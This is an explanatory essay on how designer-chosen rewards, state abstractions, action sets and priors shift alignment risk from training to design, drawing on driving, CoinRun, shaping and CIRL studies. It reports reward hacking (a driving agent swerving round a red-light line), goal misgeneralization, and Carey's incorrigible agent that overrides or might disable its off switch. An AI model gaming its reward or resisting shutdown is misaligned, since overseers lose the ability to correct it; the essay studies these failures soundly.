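# How hand-built domain structure moves alignment risk from the learner to the designer

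## What is hand-built structure, and which two errors does it trade?

Hand-built structure is anything that limits or steers what an AI system can represent, express, value or do, and that a designer fixes before the system starts to learn. Examples include a formula that scores the system's behaviour, a list of permitted actions, a small programming language in which the system must write its answers, and a set of rules dictated by an expert. Such structure is useful because a system that could learn almost anything needs a great deal of data to learn the right thing. Baxter (2011) explains in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* that the space of candidate solutions must be large enough to contain a solution, yet small enough that a reasonable amount of training data leads to a reliable one. Experts typically narrow this space by hand.

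Experts make mistakes, so hand-built structure matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers, or the people they affect, want. The *intended objective* is what those people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A system can miss it because the designer built in the wrong thing, or because training instilled the wrong thing even though the design allowed the right one. More structure tends to leave the system fewer wrong things to learn, but it gives the designer more chances to build in the wrong thing.

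### What the designers of one driving agent fixed

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained software to drive simulated cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to run it in a real vehicle. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score: the software drives, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the software toward behaviour that scores higher. Each episode put 32 vehicles into a patch of the city 200 metres square. No human driving data went in, but a good deal of human judgement did. Before training began the researchers had settled these things:

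- **The reward.** The agent earns 0.25 for each waypoint on its route. It loses reward for hitting a vehicle or the road edge (more at higher speed), for crossing a red light's stop line and for harsh acceleration. Small extra terms reward keeping near the lane centre, pointing along the road and keeping moving.
- **The description of the state.** The agent receives the nearest 63 objects and 200 pieces of road. Objects come with size and speed but no label, so only those properties separate a pedestrian from a car. Stop signs and yield signs appear as the same kind of line.
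- **The actions.** There are seven accelerations and thirteen steering angles. The simulator's default grid had only sharp angles, and early agents struggled to keep the car straight until the researchers swapped in gentler ones.
- **The physics.** The researchers added a friction limit after early agents took bends at speeds no real car could hold.

Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step, and training pushes the policy toward the highest total. Some of the Tartu reward terms measure an outcome people want, such as not crashing. The term that rewards staying near the lane centre is a *shaping reward*, which is extra reward added to guide learning, based on the designer's theory of what good driving looks like. With language models, the score often comes from a *grader*, a program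 or second model that marks the output. Merging stop signs with yield signs is a *state abstraction*, a mapping that treats different situations as the same, so the agent cannot respond to the difference.

A designer can also restrict the form of the policy itself. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, required the policy of a simulated racing car to be a short program in a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. They narrowed the choice further with a *template*, which they call a sketch. This is a partly written program whose gaps a search procedure fills. In their template, the car switches between standard feedback controllers, and the search finds the numbers inside each controller and the conditions for switching. The resulting accelerator program reads two of the 29 available sensors,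 track position and engine speed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, treat a language and a neural network architecture as the same sort of choice. Each defines a class of policies, and learning can only return a policy from that class.

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program or agent must do, which people can use to check it. A *shield* works while the agent runs, and blocks or replaces any action that could break a safety rule according to a formal model. An *expert system* applies rules that its builders wrote down from human experts to reach conclusions, and it may learn nothing. Rule-based planners for driving are similar. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they handle regular driving well but need special rules for each more complex scenario. If no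 part of a system learns, every error in its behaviour comes from the people who wrote it.

### The perfect-learner test

Most systems combine hand-built structure with learning, so a failure can come from either. A failure is *designer misspecification* if even a perfect learner with unlimited data, working inside the same structure, would not do what the designer intended. In that case, the error is in the structure. If the perfect learner would do what the designer intended but the real system does not, the failure is *learned misalignment*.

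Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early form of this test in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They separated a wrong objective, which does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from a correct objective that fails because the training data is poor or the model is not expressive enough. Hubinger (2020) uses the same limit to define "outer alignment" in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, and "outer" and "inner" misalignment are the most common labels for roughly this division. Both versions apply only to the objective, whereas the test above covers the whole structure, so a language too poor to express the right policy also counts as the designer's error.

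The Tartu agent often ran stop signs in CARLA, a public driving simulator that penalises cars for not stopping at them. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations and found that in 62% of them, the junction had no other vehicle that the car had to deal with. The reward contained no term for stopping, so a perfect learner would also have driven across those junctions. This is designer misspecification if the car is meant to follow CARLA's rules. It is less clearly so if the car is meant for Tartu, because the researchers chose to merge stop signs with yield signs. Yield signs far outnumber stop signs there, and the researchers did not want a car that halts at every line. The test therefore requires an intended objective, and the same structure can pass for one city and fail for another.

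Sometimes the test can be done without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took reward functions from published research and calculated the total reward for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could do this for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the trip with the crash the higher total. Better training cannot fix this, because a better optimiser would only reach the wrong answer more reliably.

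### Errors that training adds

The Tartu agent also sometimes stopped partway through a tight turn in CARLA, even though it had room to finish. The researchers suspect that such turns differed too much from anything on the Tartu map. If so, this is a learned failure, since the reward favoured completing the turn and the available actions presumably allowed it. But stopping there shows only incompetence, and alignment researchers worry more about *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations even though the reward was correct in training.

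The first experiments designed to show this were small. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging skilfully. A perfect learner with experience of coins in every position would have fetched the coin, so the error was in what the agent learned, not in the reward.

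They then asked what the agent had learned instead. In levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, it kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change its estimates. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned different wrong targets. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

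*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of the effect that nobody had set out to produce. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though its inputs included its past rewards. The researchers built most of their other examples to show the effect, and they say these reveal little about how often it happens.

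Later work is more systematic but still uses toy environments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairings of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairings held back from the fit. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Colour mattered more in one of the 2022 mazes, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither result establishes a general rule about which feature matters more.

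The training method matters too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows theoretically that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

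CoinRun also shows a weakness in the test, which doesn't specify where the unlimited data comes from. Commenters raised this with Hubinger as soon as the definition appeared. If the data consists of endless levels of the training kind, a perfect learner could always run right and collect full reward, so the failure would look like the designer's. It is more useful to assume that the data covers every situation in which the system will operate, because only then does the test separate the effects of the structure from those of the training set. Even then, the test works best when the reward is a formula. If people decide the reward by judgement, there may be no fact about what they would have given in a situation that never arose. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo avoids the hypothetical by asking whether the misbehaviour was caused mainly by incorrect rewards during training or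 by the way the system generalised from them. That question is easier to apply to a real failure, but many failures have more than one main cause.

### Reward hacking belongs to both

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward or its checks, without doing what the designer intended. The Tartu agent did it at traffic lights. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the road, with a penalty for crossing it, but the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that in about 16% the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the line. (Most of the rest came from a mismatch between the two simulators over what counts as running a light.)

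The flaw is in the designers' reward, and a perfect learner would take the detour whenever it lost less reward than waiting. But the agent had to learn to exploit the flaw, and it might not have. Gigaflow, the earlier system that the Tartu team followed, ran very few red lights, although its reward for them was, as far as the team can tell, very similar. A designer's error can therefore go unnoticed in a reward for a long time. Langosco and colleagues point out that the score is one way to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. An agent that hacks its reward scores well by the formula, while the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores badly.

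### Hard and soft structure

Data cannot overturn *hard structure*. *Soft structure* only sets a starting point or a preference, and data can overturn it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the difference with curve fitting. A designer who expects a simple relationship can permit only quadratic curves, and if the truth has more bends in it, extra data will not help. Or the designer can permit every power of x up to the fifteenth and charge for the high ones, by minimising

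misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient on xʲ. Points along a straight line then produce a straight line, because it fits and costs least, while a more complicated pattern justifies the higher terms. In Wilson's tests this penalised curve did at least as well as a quadratic and as an unpenalised fifteenth-order curve, at every size of dataset. Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. For fitting data that is persuasive. A designer who needs a guarantee that a car will never do some particular thing has a reason to want hardness all the same.

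The Tartu steering grid, the merged signs and the reward formula are all hard. Other rewards can outweigh the formula's red-light penalty, but no amount of driving changes the formula. In the racing-car system, the template is hard and the search's preference for shorter programs is soft.

Unlimited data would correct a mistake in soft structure, so the perfect-learner test does not detect it, but real training may leave it in place. Brown and Young found that what an agent came to value in its first round of training persisted through a second round with a different goal. The second round's mazes did not contain the old goal object, so the agent never saw the evidence that would have corrected its values.

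### In what sense the risk moves

One sense is technical and concerns where the error sits. Once the map shows stop and yield signs as one thing, the Tartu agent cannot learn a bad habit peculiar to stop signs. It cannot learn the good habit either, and whether that matters now depends on the researchers' judgement about Tartu's streets. The place where things can go wrong has shifted from training to the map. The amount of risk need not stay the same on the way. A correct restriction removes errors and adds none, and a wrong one can make failure certain. (Learning theory has a formal counterpart, which splits a learner's total error into a part due to the restriction and a part due to learning within it.)

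The other sense is accountability, meaning who could have prevented the failure. Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The two senses often agree, as they do for the seven reward functions that favour a crash. They differ in CoinRun, where the reward was right and the error arose in learning, but whoever chose the training levels could have largely prevented it by moving a few coins. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends deciding explicitly which duties fall to the reward function and which to the training process. The developer controls both, so the division helps an engineer find the fault but doesn't excuse the developer, legally or otherwise, for leaving it there.

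## What does restricting a learner gain, and what does it cost?

A learner with no restrictions on the rules it considers and no preferences among them cannot learn anything about cases it has not seen. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) gave the standard argument, which a small example illustrates. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe a situation, so there are 32 possible situations, and the learner must find the rule that labels each one safe or unsafe. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such rules. After a teacher supplies the correct labels for 20 situations, 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit. For each of the other 12 situations, 2,048 of these rules label it safe and 2,048 label it unsafe, because every rule can be paired with another that differs only on that situation. The learner can therefore do no better than chance on those 12.

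Mitchell used *bias* as a neutral term for anything, other than fit to the examples, that makes a learner choose one rule over another. A preference for short rules is a bias, and so is a language that cannot express most of the 4.3 billion rules.

No learner that a computer can run handles every pattern, so a designer cannot avoid choosing a bias. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines the best-known attempt at a universal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The obstacle is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor never learns to predict, by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The designer's choice of bias affects which patterns the learner fails on.

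Utgoff and Mitchell pointed out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982) that if a designer restricts a learner to an unsuitable language for describing concepts, the right concept may be impossible to describe and so impossible to learn. They proposed a system that could extend its own language.

### Asymptotic bias and overfitting

François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, put gain and cost into one equation. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot see the full state of its environment, so it must act on its history of observations. The designer chooses a mapping φ that sorts these histories into a limited number of abstract states. The loss is the gap between the best achievable expected reward and what the learned policy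 earns, and it splits in two:

total loss = asymptotic bias + overfitting.

*Asymptotic bias* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. *Overfitting* is the extra loss, on average, that comes from having only a limited amount. (Bias here is a quantity of lost reward, a narrower meaning than Mitchell's.) The asymptotic bias depends mainly on the designer's φ, and it satisfies

asymptotic bias ≤ 2εR_max / (1 − γ)³.

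Rewards in each step range from 0 to R_max. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. ε measures how much relevant information φ loses. An ideal observer with the full history would assign a probability to each possible hidden state, and one with only φ's summary might assign different probabilities. The bound holds if the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most ε for every history. A summary that loses nothing relevant has ε = 0, and the sum can never exceed 2.

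For overfitting, the bound is

overfitting ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[ (1/2n) ln( 2|φ||A|^(1+|φ|) / δ ) ].

Here |φ| is the number of abstract states and |A| is the number of actions. The data contain n recorded transitions for each pair of abstract state and action. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The large term, |A|^|φ|, is the number of policies the designer's description allows, since each policy chooses one action for each abstract state.

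With 2 actions and δ = 0.05, going from 10 abstract states to 1,000 raises the logarithm from 13.6 to 704.4. The overfitting bound is proportional to the square root of that logarithm, so it rises by a factor of about 7.2 at any fixed n. This factor understates the effect of adding states, because keeping n fixed with a hundred times as many states requires a hundred times as much data. If the total amount of data stays the same and is spread evenly, the bound rises by a factor of about 72. More data lowers the overfitting bound in proportion to 1/√n but doesn't lower the bias bound, which doesn't contain n.

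François-Lavet and colleagues call both bounds loose. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, no policy can earn more than 20 in total. Even with only 10 abstract states, the overfitting bound does not drop below 20 until n passes about 10,900. The bias bound stays above 20 unless ε is less than 0.00125. The bounds are therefore too loose to use for choosing a state description, and the researchers recommend testing candidate policies on data held back from training. The formulas do show the direction in which each kind of loss moves.

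Their experiments show the same pattern. They generated 50 random environments, each with 5 hidden states, 5 possible observations and 2 actions, and recorded between 2 and 5,000 runs of 100 random steps. Then they computed policies that used only the latest observation, or also one or two earlier steps, which gave 5, 50 or 500 abstract states. With only a few runs, the shortest history gave the best policies, and the best length increased with more data. In a more realistic test, an agent managed a battery and a hydrogen store for a simulated household, using solar output recorded in Belgium. A short history again did better when the researchers reduced the variety of the data, and a longer one did better when they restored it.

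### Whether a large space must be expensive

The overfitting bound charges the designer for every policy the description allows, including absurd ones that no sensible learner would pick. Wilson prefers a bound that charges only for the hypothesis h that the learner ends up with:

expected error ≤ error on the training data + Δ√[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

P(h) is a weight that someone gives h before seeing the data, Δ is the range of possible errors, and n is now the number of examples. The weights can cover an infinite space of hypotheses if they sum to at most 1. If the learner finds a good hypothesis that had a high weight, the size of the space adds no penalty. Wilson calls the "trade-off" between bias and variance (how much the learned result changes from one dataset to another) a misnomer, because a large model with a preference for simple answers can have little of either.

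There is evidence for this beyond curve fitting. Wilson cites work on models of molecules, which behave the same way however they are rotated. A soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as building the symmetry in, and it did much better where the data had only an approximate symmetry. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, similarly argues that the hard limits on what large neural networks can represent matter less than the soft constraints inside those limits. François-Lavet and colleagues saw part of the effect when they replaced their table-based method with a neural network. The network overfitted less, but a long history still hurt when data were scarce.

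All of this concerns expected error, though, and a designer may care about more than that.

### Two merged situations

An example small enough to solve exactly shows the difference. An agent faces situation A 90% of the time and situation B 10%. "Go" earns 1 in A and −5 in B, while "stop" always earns 0. The designer's state description merges A and B, so the agent must treat them alike.

Always going earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 on average, always stopping earns 0, and going some of the time earns something in between. The best merged policy is therefore to always go. An agent that could tell the situations apart would go in A and stop in B, averaging 0.9. The gap of 0.5 is pure asymptotic bias, so more examples would not reduce it. They would only make the agent more certain that always going earns 0.4 on average.

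The gap comes entirely from B, where the merged policy loses 5 every time, since in A it does exactly what the better-informed policy would do. If A and B are two groups of people, group A notices nothing wrong and group B bears all the harm.

The designer can't see this from a bound on average loss. Suppose B occurs once in a thousand cases instead of once in ten, and choosing "go" there causes a loss of 500 instead of 5. Always going is still the best merged policy and the average gap is still 0.5, but each failure is a hundred times worse. To tell frequent small losses from rare large ones, the designer has to look at the worst case as well as the average, and needs some idea of what the merged category contains.

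The bias bound of François-Lavet and colleagues in a sense takes the worst case, because ε must cover every history, but it is too loose to help much here. The merged summary gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the true probabilities in B are 0 and 1, so ε is 1.8 out of a possible 2. For a single decision, with rewards shifted to run from 0 to 6, the bound is 21.6, although no choice could lose more than 6.

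Even with the same merged description and unlimited data, the agent's behaviour also depends on the mix of training examples. Going beats stopping only while B makes up less than one sixth of them. If the training data contained 20% B, the agent would learn to stop everywhere, and in the real 90:10 world it would earn 0 and harm nobody. François-Lavet and colleagues therefore treat the asymptotic bias as depending on how the data were gathered as well as on φ.

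### What a prior rules out, and what it can hide

Bayesian learning expresses a designer's preferences as probabilities. Each hypothesis starts with a *prior probability*. The learner multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A hypothesis with a prior of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the data. A hard restriction amounts to giving every hypothesis it excludes a prior of zero.

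Giving a predictor a very small starting weight is very different from giving it a weight of zero. Sterkenburg gives the relevant theorem for a learner that predicts a sequence by taking a weighted average of many predictors. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. However long the sequence runs, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any one predictor by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's starting weight. The extra loss is at most about 10 bits for a weight of one in a thousand, and about 20 bits for one in a million. This limit grows without end as the weight approaches zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee relative to a predictor with zero weight.

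A learner whose prior excludes the truth can become almost certain of something false. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner allows only two possibilities, 50% and 90%, and starts with even odds. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds in favour of 50% exceed a trillion to one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the same problem in robots that infer what a person wants from demonstrations or pushes on the robot's arm. Even robots that track uncertainty have this problem, because they compare the hypotheses with one another without checking whether any is correct. The paper proposes that the robot also estimate how well its best hypothesis explains the person's behaviour, and rely less on that input when the fit is poor.

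Giving every possibility some weight is roughly enough to keep a designer safe when the learner only predicts from a fixed stream of data, but not when it chooses its own actions. Leike and Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) by studying AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that gives a positive prior to every computable environment and then acts to maximise expected reward. The weights depend on which universal programming language defines them, and people had hoped that this choice made little difference.

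Leike and Hutter built a *dogmatic prior*. For any policy that a computer can carry out, however poor, they define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call hell. They mix this environment with an ordinary universal prior in the proportion 1 to a small number ε (unrelated to the ε above). While the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift their relative weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. If the best possible future has value 1, deviating then has an expected value below 0.01, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

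In a task that rewards correct guesses of the next binary digit, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard theoretical measure of intelligence. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction to other classes of environment.

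A dogmatic prior is soft structure by definition, since one experiment would expose the error. But the agent never runs that experiment, and its predictions about the actions it does take can be perfectly accurate. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. Adding exploration helps in the long run, but it requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. However, hell doesn't deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, and a far-sighted agent does learn to act well in some environments where no mistake is permanent.

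Leike and Hutter chose this prior to do damage, and they call the programming languages behind it unnatural, so nobody is likely to write such a prior by accident. But their result shows that ruling nothing out doesn't guarantee good performance for an agent that acts. A milder version of the problem seems easy to produce. For instance, a large penalty could keep an agent away from the situations in which it would find out that the penalty was a mistake.

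### From statistical error to misalignment

Asymptotic bias resembles designer misspecification, and overfitting resembles learned misalignment. The first match is fairly close. Asymptotic bias is the reward that a perfect learner would still lose with unlimited data, which is the loss the perfect-learner test looks for, and the theory quantifies it. Program synthesis has corresponding theorems, with a programming language in place of φ. But this loss is measured using the reward function the designer wrote, so it doesn't reveal errors in that function. If the reward function is wrong, a policy can have no asymptotic bias and no overfitting and still behave very badly.

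Overfitting is a poor proxy for learned misalignment. It shrinks with more data of the same kind, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would still have done so after training on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end. An overfitted policy may also perform badly without pursuing a wrong goal.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to language models many times and split the error into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They treat failure that is mostly bias as misalignment. They then divide the bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from the intended one. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, the variance and the first part of the bias will shrink toward zero as models grow more capable, leaving mostly the designer's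 error. This is a plausible argument for worrying more about designers as learners improve, but it remains a conjecture, because they believe their own tasks involved no meaningful misspecification and so could not test it.

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. In one experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface, and they repeatedly fell short. Their error was consistent, but nobody would call them misaligned. One of the researchers conceded in the comments that some of the writing had overstated the implications, but defended the link between misalignment and bias. A model that schemed towards an outcome nobody wanted would reach it consistently, and this would show up as bias. The two positions are compatible. A model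 that consistently pursues a wrong goal will make consistent errors, at least in tests where the goal affects its behaviour, but a model can also make consistent errors without pursuing any goal.

The agent with the merged situations, for example, harms the people in B every time, yet it has no wrong goal and would learn to stop if the designer separated the two situations. The lack of a wrong goal may not matter much to the people in B, but it matters for the repair because nothing in the agent works against the fix.

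Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an agent for which a designer's error does become misalignment in the full sense. Carey uses a theory of cooperation in which the agent is unsure what the human values and learns it from instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that such an agent has a reason to let the human switch it off, because the instruction is evidence that carrying on would be bad. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 in one condition and −50 in another, equally likely, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the human knows which condition holds. In 10% of cases the agent's formula contains a sign error, so that it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so nothing the human could tell the agent about the condition would change its choice. The agent therefore takes the risky action when it is worth −50 in 5% of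 all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

Adding an off switch that the faulty agent may choose to obey changes nothing. The agent's prior gives no weight to its formula being wrong, so it treats the human's order as a mistake. Carey notes that a wrong prior over the human's values could cause the same problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this limit and adds one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised themselves. If the agent can get the information it would learn from the human's order elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide.

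Carey's partial remedy adds more hard structure, a shutdown command that the agent must obey whatever it believes. A human who orders the safe action, and then shutdown if the agent disobeys, now averages 0.9. The designer has to get one small module right instead of an entire prior and reward function. But if a route avoids the point where the command works, the faulty version of the agent takes it, and the human again loses on average.

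## When does a hand-written reward ask for the wrong thing?

An early example of a faulty reward function comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach a distant goal, so in their first experiments they added a shaping reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

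Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer. The designer adds a reward for getting the ball, and the robot vibrates against it, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. A perfect learner would do the same in both cases, so both failures are designer misspecification.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this problem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

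F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem holds that adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were.

The reason is that the potentials along the way cancel. Over N steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

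If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero for any bounded potential, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot choose where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's total by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Suppose the bicycle is 10 metres from the goal, moves 4 metres closer and then moves 4 metres back. A naive bonus of 1 for each metre closer gives a reward of 4 for this loop, and 4 more for every repeat. With Φ equal to minus the distance and γ = 1, moving closer gives a reward of −6 − (−10) = 4 and moving back gives −10 − (−6) = −4, so the loop's total reward is 0.

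A naive bonus can outweigh even a large reward for the real goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total. An agent that repeats this for 1,000 steps collects 500, and without discounting it always gains by continuing.

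Small departures from the formula also matter. Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the designer unknowingly adds a reward for being in high-potential states. With γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal in metres, the agent loses an extra 1 in reward on every step it spends 100 metres away. This might be harmless, but the theorem no longer applies.

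Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any shaping reward without the potential form makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such a bonus safely, but its safety depends on facts about that environment, so it may fail when the agent moves to another one.

### Where an episode ends

The cancellation leaves a final term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which can favor the wrong outcome when training runs can end in different states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing, but the designer has given it a potential of 1,000. Entering the second earns 100, and its potential is 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the state that earns nothing gets the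 higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state that ends each episode, including when the time limit runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

Under this rule, a car that crashes 10 metres from its destination gets a shaping reward of about +10 at the moment of impact, because its potential jumps from about −10 to 0. But the total shaping reward is the same for a crash as for a safe arrival from the same starting point. The shaping therefore doesn't discourage crashes, and the designer has to rely on the true reward alone to make crashing worse.

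### A starting guess or a new objective

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as changing its initial Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. The proof compares two learners. One starts with some table of Q-values and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to every value for state s.

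If both learners have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most agents choose by comparing the actions in their current state, so the two learners behave identically.

Potential-based shaping is therefore a starting guess about how good each state is, which makes it soft structure in the terms used earlier. Enough experience corrects a bad guess, although an agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal for the first time. The naive bicycle bonus, by contrast, is part of what the agent maximises, so more experience would only have made the agent better at circling.

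Wiewiora proved this only for agents that store their values in tables, and left agents with continuous states to future work. The theorem of Ng and colleagues is limited in a more basic way. It shows that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the wrong policy.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used direct bonuses without the guarantee of potential-based shaping. This conflicts with what Parr tells students, that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". In the 2023 tests, potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to how the researchers scaled the reward terms, which made tuning easier.

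### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They developed eight checks for reward functions, including the earlier comparison of a crash with a parked car. Failing a check in the top four rows below shows that the reward has a fault, and failing one in the bottom four is a warning.

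| Check | Question for the designer | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of driving instead of a result, without a guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 reward functions put a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | At what crash rate do driving and staying parked score the same? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
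| Learnable loophole | Does a trained agent's bad habit earn it extra reward? | No blatant cases, but a racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | Does the reward omit a result people care about? | Rewarding progress but ignoring passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Do two terms count the same result? | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
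| Incomplete description | Does the paper state the reward, discount, time step and ending conditions? | 1 of 10 papers did so thoroughly |

The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, for deviating from straight steering and for having the turn signal on. It is easy to find situations where such rules of thumb are wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none separated the shaping reward from the true one. Without that separation, nobody can check whether the shaping changes the best policy.

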